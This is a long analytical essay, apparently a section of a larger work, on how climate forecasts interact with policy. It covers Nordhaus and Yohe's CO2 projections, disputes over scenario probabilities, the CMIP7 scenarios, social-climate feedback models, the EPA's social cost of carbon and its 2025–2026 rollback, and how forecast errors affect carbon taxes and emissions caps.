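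Nordhaus and Yohe did not include policy among their ten inputs. They added a carbon tax by hand, as an extra term in the price of fossil fuel, and tried it only on the single most likely run, which reached 780 ppm without a tax. A permanent worldwide tax of $10 per ton of coal (or the equivalent in other fossil fuels) lowered that to about 760 ppm, whether it began in 1980 or in 2025. A "stringent" tax that rose to $90 by 2060 lowered it to 661 ppm. In today's money, the $10 and $90 taxes would very roughly be about $25 and more than $200 per tonne of CO2.

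They concluded, with many caveats, that only forceful taxes would make a big difference and that adapting to a warmer world would probably cost less. A government that believed them had less reason to tax carbon, and without a tax, CO2 was more likely to follow the untaxed path they had forecast. It is unknown whether the chapter discouraged any government from acting, but a forecast that policy will achieve little could easily be self-fulfilling.

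The 540 to 1,440 ppm range therefore covers only outcomes in which governments never act. Because it comes with percentiles and a median, readers can easily mistake it for a range of everything that could happen.

The forecast looks very accurate so far, though partly by luck. The average of the 1,000 runs reached 425 ppm in 2025, within a few ppm of the measured level. But the chapter gives the measured level in 1975 as 331 ppm, while the paths in its tables start at about 340. Nordhaus and Yohe also expected emissions of 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000, when real emissions from fossil fuels were almost 7 billion. Emissions in their model then grew faster than real ones, reaching 10.2 billion tonnes in 2025 (about 37 billion tonnes of CO2), close to the real figure.

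The agreement also doesn't show that they were right to leave out policy. In their tax runs, the CO2 level in 2025 is 428 ppm with no tax and 425 ppm with the stringent tax, which started in 2000. By 2100 the difference is 119 ppm. CO2 builds up so slowly that a forecaster could be completely wrong about climate policy and still get the 2020s right, so accuracy over the first forty years is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate over the next seventy-five.

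### Whether to put probabilities on human choices

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presented 40 scenarios, produced with six computer models. None of them included new climate policies. The report did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or name one as the most likely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought the scenarios left out what governments most needed to know. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In their view, emissions over a century depend on choices people have not yet made, so nobody can assign them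 probabilities as physicists do for a repeatable experiment.

The IPCC (2007) still reported both positions six years later. Those who wanted probabilities warned that if experts did not supply them, decision-makers would make up their own without the techniques experts use to control bias. Their opponents replied that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the numbers to put into it. They argued that probabilities from experts would then look more precise than anyone's knowledge justified.

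The warning proved correct almost at once. To get a single range for future warming, climate modellers had to weight the scenarios, and they treated 35 of them as equally likely. Equal weights favour whichever kind of future people happened to write the most scenarios about. If three teams submit versions of a coal-heavy future and one submits a low-carbon future, equal weighting gives the coal-heavy future a 75% chance.

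In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme use the term "reflexive" uncertainty for the uncertainty that arises because people respond to forecasts. More climate research doesn't reduce it. Uncertainty about how strongly CO2 warms the planet, by contrast, is a gap in knowledge, and the answer will be the same whatever scientists publish.

Reflexive uncertainty makes probabilities harder to estimate, but not impossible. Pollsters and insurers routinely estimate the probability of human choices. In the previous section's example, a forecast of 610 ppm gave a 60% chance of a carbon tax, and that probability was correct after governments had read the forecast. A probability for an emissions scenario must also account for the effect of publishing it, which the people who weighted the IPCC scenarios equally did not attempt to do.

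Grübler and Nakićenović have a stronger case when the reader of the forecast is also the person making the choice. Both sides of the dispute wrote as though there were only one kind of reader. A finance minister who hears that there is a 60% chance she will introduce a tax learns nothing about whether she should. She needs to know what will happen with the tax and without it. An official planning flood defences in Bangladesh, which emits well under 1% of the world's CO2, needs Schneider's probabilities and can use the same 60% much as a farmer uses a weather forecast.

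### The scenarios for the next IPCC report

Researchers have now replaced the scenarios three times. The latest set, for the IPCC's seventh assessment report, still has no probabilities, but its assumption about policy has changed. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios that climate modelling groups around the world will run. The set is small because each run of a large climate model takes a lot of computing. No scenario describes a world without climate policy. The scenarios start from the policies in force in 2025, which governments then weaken, keep or strengthen.

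Results from the large climate models will take time. Meanwhile, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the emissions through a simple climate model with 841 different settings, chosen to match past warming and the IPCC's assessment of how sensitive the climate is. The table gives median warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900, with the 5–95% range in brackets.

| Scenario | What governments do | Net CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
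|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | Roll back, then cut to net zero between mid-century and 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Keep them until 2040, then cut to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Keep warming likely below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
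| Low-to-negative | Cut later, then remove CO2 from the air on a large scale | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Return to about 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The ranges in the last column cover only uncertainty about the climate. Each range shows what might happen if governments did exactly what the second column describes, and does not account for the chance that they won't.

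The medium scenario is a strict current-policy forecast. It includes policies that governments are officially carrying out, but leaves out Paris Agreement pledges and net-zero targets that no actual policy backs up. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that it is not a "most likely" scenario. Hausfather thinks policies will probably keep getting stronger, as they have for two decades, though they can also weaken, as they have in the United States under President Trump. If he is right, 2.9°C is too high as a prediction, but it is still the right baseline for measuring the effect of a proposed law.

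The high scenario requires governments to abandon existing policies, countries to stop cooperating, and clean energy costs to stop falling, so it isn't "business as usual" either. Even then, it stays far below RCP8.5, the old coal-heavy pathway that many people took for business as usual.

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give their scenarios probabilities because these depend on subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. They still had to judge likelihood, because they require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They want the high scenario to be as high as is plausible, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They therefore had to decide that warming of 3.3°C was likely enough to include and that the 4.7°C Hausfather calculates for the top scenario of the previous set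 was not. They admit that this is subjective and that the real future might fall outside the range, but they do not estimate how likely that is or how far outside it could fall.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also asked the teams that produced the emissions paths to leave out the damage that climate change does to farming, energy use and economic growth. Other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. They also left it out because existing models cover only some kinds of damage, often crudely. As a result, the high scenario combines 3.3°C of warming with an economy unaffected by it, so they call the scenario plausible only on the assumption that there is no damage.

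The same rule causes problems for policy, because damage is one reason governments act. In the medium-to-low scenario, governments begin cutting emissions faster after 2040, partly because people have seen more of the effects of climate change. The turn in the high-to-low scenario could have the same cause. The story behind each scenario includes a political reaction to warming, but the equations do not. The scenario designers chose the date of the reaction, and a different date would change the warming. If governments keep today's policies until 2040 and then tighten them, warming in 2100 is 2.3°C instead of 2.9°C, but the scenarios give no basis for judging whether 2040 is a better guess than 2030 or 2060.

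### A model in which governments react

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, tried to calculate the reaction instead of choosing it. They started from a no-policy path that leads to 3.9°C of warming and built a model of how public opinion, politics and technology might pull the world away from it. The model works through the same steps for every year:

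1. **Opinion.** The population consists of people who support climate policy, people who oppose it and people who are neutral. They drift towards the opinions of those around them, but this happens slowly if supporters and opponents rarely meet.
2. **Policy.** One number, a carbon price, stands for all climate policy. It rises or falls with the balance of opinion. The stronger the political system's bias towards the status quo, the larger the majority it takes to move the price. Earlier changes can make later ones easier, as when new wind companies lobby for more support, or harder, as when threatened industries fight back.
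3. **Technology and behaviour.** A higher carbon price cuts emissions, and the cuts last, because power stations and factories do. Clean technology also gets cheaper as people install more of it. Some individuals change their own habits, and supporters who do so may become more persuasive.
4. **Emissions.** The rich countries of the OECD act first and the rest of the world follows some years later. Warming itself also changes emissions, mainly by slowing economic growth. The central estimate is a cut of about 3% per degree.
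5. **Climate.** A simple climate model converts the emissions into a global temperature.
6. **Perception.** People notice unusual weather, and this can change their opinion in the following year. They may compare it only with the past eight years, in which case a cool spell feels cold even in a much hotter world. Opponents of climate policy may also discount hot years.

These steps can reinforce one another, so a little more support for climate policy at the start can shift the model abruptly to a very different outcome for the century. For example, clean technology gets cheaper only after a policy has paid for the first installations. If too few people support climate policy at the start, there is no policy and costs never begin to fall, however quickly experience would have lowered them.

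Nobody knows the right values for most of the numbers in such a model, such as the strength of the bias towards the status quo. To narrow some of them down, Moore and colleagues ran the opinion and policy parts of the model 20,000 times with different values, and gave more weight to runs that came close to actual opinion polls and carbon prices in nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The polls suggested that opinions change slowly and that weather has a fairly small effect on them. To set the effect of a carbon price on emissions, they used an earlier study's estimate that Sweden's price cut emissions by 12.5% in 2005. As a check, they left out one year of data at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who did not support climate policy.

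They then ran the whole model 100,000 times, simulating the years 2020 to 2100 and drawing new values for 22 uncertain numbers in each run. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into five groups of similar paths.

| Group | Share of runs | What happens | Warming by the 2090s (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 | 2.3 |
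| Aggressive action | 28.2% | Support spreads quickly and emissions reach zero by 2060 | 1.8 |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | Carbon prices rise as in the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive | 3.0 |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | Opinion and politics move slowly, and emissions peak around 2050 | 3.1 |
| Little and late | 1.8% | A divided public and unresponsive politics delay policy until after 2080 | 3.6 |

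In 98% of the runs, warming was at least half a degree below the no-policy figure, and in 28% it stayed below 2°C. No group of runs met the 1.5°C goal, but the model leaves out technologies that remove CO2 from the air, which other modellers rely on to reach it. The outcome depended mainly on how fast opinions spread, how readily politicians followed them and how well clean technology worked, and rarely on individual behaviour. Similar policy effort can also produce different results. In the "Technical challenges" group, governments try as hard as on the modal path, but the world ends up 0.7°C hotter than on that path.

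The modal path is 0.6°C cooler than the medium scenario in the 2026 set. A gap of roughly that size would be expected if governments keep tightening their policies instead of freezing them in 2025, though the two studies also differ in their models and starting dates. The modal path happens to match the median warming in the medium-to-low scenario, in which governments wait until 2040 to tighten their policies.

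### How far to trust the percentages

It is tempting to read 48.4% as the probability of the modal path, and Moore and colleagues do speak of a substantial probability of meeting the 2°C target. The percentages depend heavily on choices that the data did not settle. Eleven of the uncertain numbers had no historical check in the model, and for nearly all of these Moore and colleagues made every value in a chosen range equally likely. A wider range for the cost of clean technology would have changed the size of the groups. They acknowledge other limits:

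- The model counts only explicit carbon prices, so it ignores what governments do through regulation and fuel taxes.
- It assumes that cutting emissions costs about as much everywhere as it did in Sweden.
- The character of a political system stays the same for eighty years in each run, so there are no revolutions or constitutional reforms.

The model also assumes that the rest of the world follows the OECD. But China, the largest emitter, is not a member, and its leaders do not respond to opinion polls in the way the model supposes. The opinion data cover only eight years, so if the politics of those years was unusually favourable or unfavourable to climate policy, the model projects that bias to 2100.

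A forecast based on much less theory gave a very different answer. Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, in *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80% beyond nationally determined contributions to meet the 2 °C target* (2021), split each country's emissions into three factors: population, income per person, and CO2 emitted per dollar of income. They used past data to estimate how each factor tends to change and how much it varies, then projected many possible futures from those estimates. They found that, on current trends, the world has a 5% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, compared with 28% in Moore's model.

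Liu and Raftery's model does not represent climate policy directly. Past policies affect its forecast only because they helped reduce the CO2 emitted per dollar of GDP, and the model projects such reductions into the future. Its 5% is therefore roughly the chance if governments and engineers keep making improvements at about their past rate. Moore and colleagues let policy effort grow as support spreads and technology gets cheaper. Their 28% depends on that acceleration, for which there is less historical evidence.

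An advantage of the statistical approach is that researchers can test it by fitting the model to older data and checking its predictions against later years. But such a test favors models that assume the future will resemble the past, and a serious climate policy is meant to make the future different.

Liu and Raftery also gave figures that are more useful to a government than the 5%. If every country met its 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement and kept cutting emissions at the same rate afterward, the chance of staying below 2°C would be 26%. If only the United States missed its pledge, the chance would be 18%. An American president can use the difference to estimate the effect of meeting the pledge, whereas the 5% already includes a guess about what the president will decide.

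Van Vuuren and colleagues name both studies among those that rely on judgments researchers do not widely share, and the gap between 5% and 28% supports that criticism. The probabilities can still be useful. The studies disagree mostly about whether governments will respond much more strongly to climate change than they have so far, and together they show how much depends on the answer. A set of seven scenarios without probabilities leaves that question to readers, who are usually less able to answer it than researchers are.

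Modellers are also adding feedback that the 2026 scenarios leave out. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage teams to produce extra versions of the scenarios that include climate damage. In FRIDA, a global model from 2025, economic growth produces emissions, and the resulting warming affects growth.

Such models can include reactions to warming but leave out reactions to forecasts. In Moore's model, people respond to the weather they have had and to other people's opinions, and governments respond to the people, but no one responds to projections for 2100. Real governments had such projections when they negotiated the Paris Agreement, before most of the predicted warming had happened. If both forecasts and weather influence policy, a model without forecasts may predict that serious action will start later than it really will. If reassuring forecasts make people complacent, the model may predict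 action too early, and a paper that finds warming well below the no-policy path in 98% of cases is itself a fairly reassuring forecast.

To include this effect, modellers would have to let the published forecast change opinion in step 6 and then search for a self-consistent forecast, as in the 617 ppm example. The search is easy on a computer, but estimating how strongly opinion responds to a forecast is hard. Modellers can't get this estimate from the 2013 to 2020 polls, because forecasts and hot weather were both in the news throughout, and either could have changed opinion.

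## Setting a carbon tax or an emissions cap from a forecast

Forecasts also shape climate policy without changing anyone's opinion, because governments use them to calculate carbon taxes and emissions caps. A government can set a tax equal to the damage a tonne of CO2 does, set the tax needed to meet a chosen target, or cap emissions a little below the level it expects. If its emissions forecast is too high, it will set either kind of tax too high but the cap too loose.

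### The damage from one more tonne

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm other people. For CO2, the natural tax is the social cost of carbon. To estimate it, modellers work out future damage twice, once along a baseline path of emissions and once with a little extra CO2 in one year. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this in four steps, which EPA (2024) describes. It projects population, income and emissions, converts the emissions into temperatures, converts the temperatures into damage, and discounts the damage to a present value. As a formula,

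SCC = Σ (Dₜ′ − Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Dₜ is the damage in year t on the baseline, Dₜ′ is the damage in that year if someone emits one extra tonne today, and r is the discount rate, which makes later damage count for less. The EPA's sum runs to 2300.

The baseline matters because an extra tonne usually does more harm in a hotter world. Suppose damage is a share of economic output that grows with the square of warming, and warming is proportional to the total CO2 emitted so far. Then Dₜ = aYₜTₜ², where Yₜ is output, Tₜ is warming and a is a constant. One more tonne raises Tₜ by a tiny amount λ, so it adds damage of 2aλYₜTₜ, which is proportional to Tₜ.

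Suppose warming reduces output by 0.5% per degree squared (so 2°C costs 2% of output), output in 2100 is $400 trillion, and each trillion tonnes of CO2 adds 0.45°C. If the forecast for 2100 is 3.5°C, a tonne emitted today does $6.30 of damage in that year. If the forecast is 2.8°C, it does $5.04, a fifth less. At a discount rate of 2%, those amounts are worth $1.43 and $1.14 today. The social cost of carbon is the sum of such discounted amounts over all years, and the difference between the forecasts is smaller in earlier ones. If warming rises in a straight line from 1.4°C now, the tonne does only 11% less damage in 2050 on the cooler path. The gap may widen after 2100, so the social cost of carbon could fall by more or less than a fifth.

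DICE, the climate and economic model that William Nordhaus has developed since 1992, uses a damage equation of roughly this shape. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews the alternatives. In one, proposed by Martin Weitzman in 2012, damage rises much more steeply at high temperatures, and 6°C of warming destroys half of output. With Weitzman's equation, lowering the forecast from 3.5°C to 2.8°C cuts the damage per tonne in 2100 by more than half.

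At the other extreme, Golosov and colleagues (2014) derived an optimal carbon tax that does not depend on future emissions at all. It is a constant share of current output, and the share depends only on the discount rate, on how long CO2 stays in the air and on how much output each unit of CO2 destroys. Future emissions drop out for two reasons:

- **The same loss per unit.** Each extra unit of CO2 in the air destroys the same fraction of output, however much is already there. This is plausible if two effects cancel, since each extra ppm traps less heat than the one before, while each extra degree does more harm.
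- **Richer victims.** An economy five times larger loses five times as many dollars, but people who are five times richer value each dollar a fifth as much. So future growth doesn't affect the tax either.

A government that accepted these assumptions could set its tax without forecasting emissions, so forecast feedback could not make the tax wrong. But the assumptions are strong. One is that capital wears out completely within each period of the model. Cai reports that the ratio of the tax to output varied considerably in simulations with uncertain growth and abrupt climate change. The IPCC treats warming as roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. If it is, and damage grows with the square of warming, the two effects in the first point no longer cancel.

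DICE can solve for the carbon tax and the emissions path together, so that the tax equals the social cost of carbon on the path that results from the tax. That path is therefore a self-consistent forecast. The EPA instead takes its baseline as given and estimates the cost of one more tonne of emissions along it.

### The survey behind the US figure

From 2010, US agencies used a baseline that gave equal weight to five scenarios, four of which assumed business as usual and one substantial climate action. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that the emissions projections account for how likely future climate policies were. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, followed this advice by asking experts.

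Rennert, Prest and Pizer (2021) describe the survey. The ten experts came from universities, research institutes and international organisations, and all had made long-term energy projections. They first answered questions with known answers, so the team could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Then they gave low, middle and high estimates of emissions in 2050, 2100, 2150, 2200 and 2300, and said how CO2 emissions would differ under five paths of economic growth. The team called its central case "Evolving Policies" because each expert had to account for the climate policies they expected. It chose this case because US agencies judge a new rule against a background of other policies, including likely future ones.

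On the median path, net CO2 emissions fall by about half by 2100 and then approach zero without reaching it. The experts' median estimates for 2050, assuming middling economic growth, ranged widely, from 15 to 45 billion tonnes a year, or from less than half of current emissions to almost a third more. The experts mostly named policy and technology as the main influences on emissions. They thought slow growth would reduce emissions but also make governments less ambitious about cutting them.

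The survey accounts for policy but leaves little room for governments to react to events. To build each emissions path, the team drew one percentile of the experts' estimates and kept it until 2300. Given the same economic growth, a path with unusually high emissions in 2050 therefore also has unusually high emissions in 2100. This nearly rules out a future in which alarming emissions in one decade lead to unusually strict policy a few decades later.

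A separate survey about economic growth had the opposite problem. The team asked ten economists to leave out the effects of further warming and further climate policy, but only two supplied adjusted numbers. Several said they couldn't separate climate change from everything else that might slow growth, and climate change was the most common reason given for low growth. The baseline economy may therefore already include some climate damage, which the model then subtracts again.

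The EPA used both surveys in the estimates it published in December 2023. The central estimate was $190 for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2%. Federal agencies were to use the estimates when they wrote rules and reviewed projects (Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich 2024, *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*). Canada had adopted the same numbers in April 2023, after seeing the draft. So the experts' guesses about future climate policy helped determine a figure that two governments planned to use in making climate policy.

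The EPA's figure for the damage per tonne of CO2 roughly tripled even though the baseline, projected emissions from 2000 to 2300, had fallen by more than two-thirds. The lower baseline did push the figure down, but the EPA had also updated its damage estimates and lowered its discount rate. Damage 75 years away counts for about twice as much at 2% as at 3%, the central rate in the earlier estimates. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) called the increase "weird" given the lower emissions, but it assumed that the damage per tonne depends entirely on the baseline.

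The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against climate regulation, made a better argument about the older estimates. CEI (2023) pointed out that those estimates used baseline emissions more than three times as high as the new survey's, and argued that this inflated the estimated damage from each tonne. The argument is correct if damage rises faster than warming.

### Whether the figure counts policy twice

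A baseline that includes expected policies projects less warming than one without new policy, so it gives a lower social cost of carbon. Governments then use that lower figure to decide whether to adopt the policies the baseline already assumes, which looks like counting those policies twice.

A single rule that prevents a billion tonnes of emissions lowers warming by less than a thousandth of a degree, so the damage per tonne is practically the same whether or not the baseline includes that rule. The damage per tonne should be estimated at the temperatures that will actually occur, and expected policy is the best guide to those temperatures.

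The choice of baseline changes the estimated benefit of climate policy as a whole. Suppose the expected policies together lower warming in 2100 from 3.5°C to 2.8°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, the damage they prevent in that year is proportional to 3.5² − 2.8² = 4.41. Valuing every avoided tonne at the marginal damage for 2.8°C gives 2 × 2.8 × 0.7 = 3.92, which is 11% too low. Using the marginal damage for 3.5°C gives 4.9, which is 11% too high.

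Catherine Kling, one of the EPA's peer reviewers, asked the agency to show how expected policy had affected emissions and the final dollar figure. Another reviewer, Wolfram Schlenker, asked it to separate uncertainty about policy from uncertainty about things like population growth, since policies are choices. EPA (2023) replied that it could do neither because the public data did not include the survey's other case, "Current Laws and Regulations". It added that modeling how governments choose policies would require evidence on how countries respond to warming, new technology and one another's emissions cuts.

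The survey's median path is close to an IPCC scenario that leads to about 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, while Hausfather's estimate for the policies of 2025 is 2.9°C. If the damage per tonne is proportional to warming at every date, holding policy at its 2025 level would raise the $190 to very roughly $204. A gap as large as the one between 2.8°C and 3.5°C would raise it to about $238. The effect would be smaller if damage rises more slowly with temperature and larger if Weitzman is right. The EPA's $190 falls to $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and rises to $340 at 1.5%. Expected policy therefore probably changes the figure by tens of dollars at most, and half a percentage point on the discount rate changes it more.

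The lower figure could still make the forecast behind it slightly self-defeating, because emissions will exceed the experts' estimates if governments do less at $190 than they would at $204. The United States emits only about 12% of the world's greenhouse gases, which limits the effect of its own rules. But EPA cites a study by Linsenmeier and colleagues, which found that between 1988 and 2021, adoption of carbon pricing in one country made adoption elsewhere more likely. The resulting cuts abroad may exceed the cuts at home.

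Publishing the figure for both of the survey's cases would have solved much of the problem. An agency considering one rule could have used the expected-policy figure, and a legislature considering a whole programme could have seen what a tonne would cost if it did nothing.

### Where the US figure stands at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped using the social cost of carbon. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the EPA to consider eliminating it from federal permitting and regulatory decisions, and the EPA then announced it was revisiting the estimate. The White House directed agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law requires it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. In June 2025 the EPA proposed repealing limits on carbon pollution from power plants without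 putting a dollar value on the extra climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

The government has since removed many of the rules that the figure once helped to justify:

- In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The finding was the legal basis for nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act, according to Daly (2026), in *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*.
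- The same action repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, as Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* records.
- The EPA has also repealed part of the power plant standards. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a notice from the Government Accountability Office, is dated 1 October 2026.
- In late October the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, as Zycher (2026) noted in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*.

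Federal officials writing rules now count the damage from a tonne of CO2 as zero unless a law requires otherwise. Some states are taking the opposite approach. The Virginia governor's new energy plan, for example, includes language about the social cost of carbon, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026).

These repeals also make the 2023 baseline out of date. The experts gave their estimates by 2021, and much of the decline they expected depended on governments keeping or strengthening their climate pledges. If the world is hotter because the United States has abandoned its policies, each tonne still emitted will do slightly more damage than the EPA calculated.

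### Pindyck's charge of false precision

In *Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2013) calls the models behind such figures "close to useless" for policy, for three reasons. Modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the result. Their damage equations have no basis in theory or data. And the models give no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considers the most important influence on the social cost of carbon. A figure such as $190 therefore makes that cost seem better known than it is.

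Lowering the warming forecast for 2100 from 3.5°C to 2.8°C leaves the estimated damage per tonne of emissions unchanged, or cuts it by a fifth or by more than half, depending on the damage equation. No one has observed a modern economy at either level of warming, so we cannot tell from data which equation is right.

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, considers two arguments for using models to set climate policy. The first is that governments need some kind of model. The second is that modellers can allow for ignorance by giving the uncertain inputs probability distributions and running the model thousands of times, as the EPA does. Pindyck answers that running the simulations doesn't help, because a modeller who doesn't know how damage depends on temperature doesn't know the probabilities either.

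Modellers have tried to include catastrophes. Cai describes a version of DICE with five possible abrupt changes, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, each of which can make others more likely. Including them raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Models can therefore represent catastrophes, but such a large change from such uncertain inputs gives little reason to trust the precision of the result.

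The EPA's estimate leaves out most such risks. One of its reviewers, Michael Oppenheimer, said there was "really no excuse" for not attempting an upper bound. The EPA replied that cost-benefit analysis needs an average, not a bound, and that its figure was probably too low. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to the whole method. It argues that pricing pollution by the damage from one more tonne suits pollutants that disappear within days. Much of the CO2 emitted today will stay in the air far longer, so the harm from today's tonne depends on what people emit for centuries.

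Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts directly how likely an extreme outcome is and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. This is more transparent but not more precise. The average answers implied $200 a tonne or more, but the result fell to $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts.

Pindyck is right that the EPA's dollar figure deserves little trust as a measurement. But that isn't a reason for regulators to leave it out, because omitting it from a cost-benefit analysis amounts to using zero, which is harder to defend than $80 or $200. They can avoid the damage equation only if someone else has already decided how much warming to allow.

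### A tax that meets a target

Once a government has chosen a limit on warming or emissions, it can set a carbon tax without valuing the damage from climate change. The tax rate needed to stay within the limit depends heavily on what emissions would be without the tax.

Suppose the target for 2050 is 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and every $5 of tax removes a billion tonnes. If the forecast without the tax is 50 billion, the government needs a cut of 30 billion and a tax of $150. If the forecast is 40 billion, it needs a cut of 20 billion and a tax of $100. Lowering the forecast by a fifth therefore lowers the tax by a third. The closer the forecast is to the target, the more a given percentage error in the forecast changes the tax in percentage terms. The table shows what happens if the forecast is wrong.

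| Forecast without the tax (billion tonnes) | Tax per tonne | Emissions if the true level without the tax is 50 | Emissions if it is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $150 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | $100 | 30 | 20 |

An error in the forecast leads to an equal error in emissions. The example assumes that a given tax removes the same amount of emissions whatever the baseline, which has some support. Chen, Goulder and Hafstead (2018), in *The Sensitivity of CO2 Emissions under a Carbon Tax*, ran a model of the US economy with different forecasts of fuel prices, energy efficiency and growth. Emissions without a tax varied a lot with growth and energy efficiency, but the amount the tax removed varied little.

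Counting policy twice does much more harm to a target-based tax than to the social cost of carbon. Suppose the target is 20 billion tonnes, and experts forecast 35 billion instead of 50 because they expect governments to adopt a $75 tax. A finance ministry that mistakes 35 billion for the level without a tax will calculate that it needs a cut of 15 billion, and so a tax of $75. It adopts the tax, and emissions are 35 billion, as forecast. The target is missed because the tax is half what it should be. A target-based tax therefore needs a baseline without the tax, however unlikely that future is.

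When the target is a temperature, this calculation has to specify how the tax will change over time. Hänsel, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Policy Curves*, used an updated DICE to find the worldwide carbon price in 2025 that would limit warming to 2°C in 2100. In 2010 dollars, the price would have to start at about $100 if it then rose by 2% a year, about $50 if it rose by 4%, and about $25 if it rose by 8%. These prices represent all climate policies, including subsidies and regulations.

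The low starting prices depend on a forecast that governments will keep raising them through the 2040s. A price that starts at $25 and grows by 8% a year reaches about $170 by 2050. Hänsel and colleagues also varied the baseline, testing productivity growth of 0.57% to 2.35% a year and a fall of 0.88% to 2.16% a year in the CO2 emitted per dollar of output. An economy that grows quickly and becomes cleaner slowly needs a higher price to stay below the same temperature.

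### Caps that start from a forecast

Wara (2015) argues in *Instrument Choice, Carbon Emissions, and Information* that an emissions cap depends more on forecasts in practice than a carbon tax does, even though the government chooses the quantity directly. Trading schemes take three to five years to set up, and legislators want the first cuts to be gentle, so they start the cap close to the emissions they expect in the first year and lower it gradually.

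US legislators followed the forecasts almost exactly. Wara compared five emissions trading bills from 2006 to 2009 with the official forecasts of the Energy Information Administration, part of the Department of Energy. In four of them, the first year's cap was within 0.5% of the forecast. The best known, the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, set a cap of 4,627 million tonnes for 2012, the same as the forecast for the sectors it covered. The fifth bill had a much lower cap but let firms use large numbers of credits for cuts made elsewhere.

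Wara then checked 16 annual forecasts from 1999 to 2014 against actual emissions from energy. On average the forecasts were too high by 7% of 2012 emissions after three years, 12% after five and 20% after ten. The financial crisis, the switch from coal to cheap shale gas, and lower energy use per dollar of output all contributed to these errors. Because the errors came mainly from unforeseen events, they are not good evidence of forecast feedback.

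The House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, but it never became law. If it had, emissions in 2012 would have been about 12% below the cap, so firms would not have needed to cut anything that year. Allowances would have cost almost nothing instead of the $18 a tonne the government predicted. The cap would not have fallen below expected emissions until 2015, or 2025 if firms had used all the credits the bill allowed.

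Lowering every forecast by the average error would not solve this. The error after three years had a standard deviation of 255 million tonnes, while the bill would have cut emissions by only about 100 million tonnes a year. A corrected cap could easily have been too loose or too tight by two years' worth of cuts, and a cap that is too tight can make prices jump. Most schemes also let firms save unused allowances, so a surplus in one year weakens the cap in later years.

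Similar surpluses have appeared in real schemes. In the first phase of the European Union's market, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more allowances than firms needed, and the price fell almost to zero. Wara cites Lesley McAllister's survey of four schemes, which found too many allowances in all of them.

A high forecast can thus have opposite effects on emissions under a cap and under a tax. If a government overestimates future emissions and bases a tax on the estimate, the higher tax pushes emissions down, making the forecast self-defeating. A cap based on the same estimate permits the high emissions the government expected and removes a reason to reduce them, which makes the forecast slightly self-fulfilling. In the American case, the recession and cheap gas would have lowered emissions anyway, but a working carbon price would have lowered them further.

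Wara concludes that a tax is safer because its level does not depend on a forecast. That is true of a tax that legislators simply agree on, but not of one based on the social cost of carbon or on a target. Even a tax based on a forecast, though, gives firms a reason to cut emissions when the forecast turns out to be too high. An $18 tax would have cost firms $18 a tonne in 2012 whatever the recession did to emissions.

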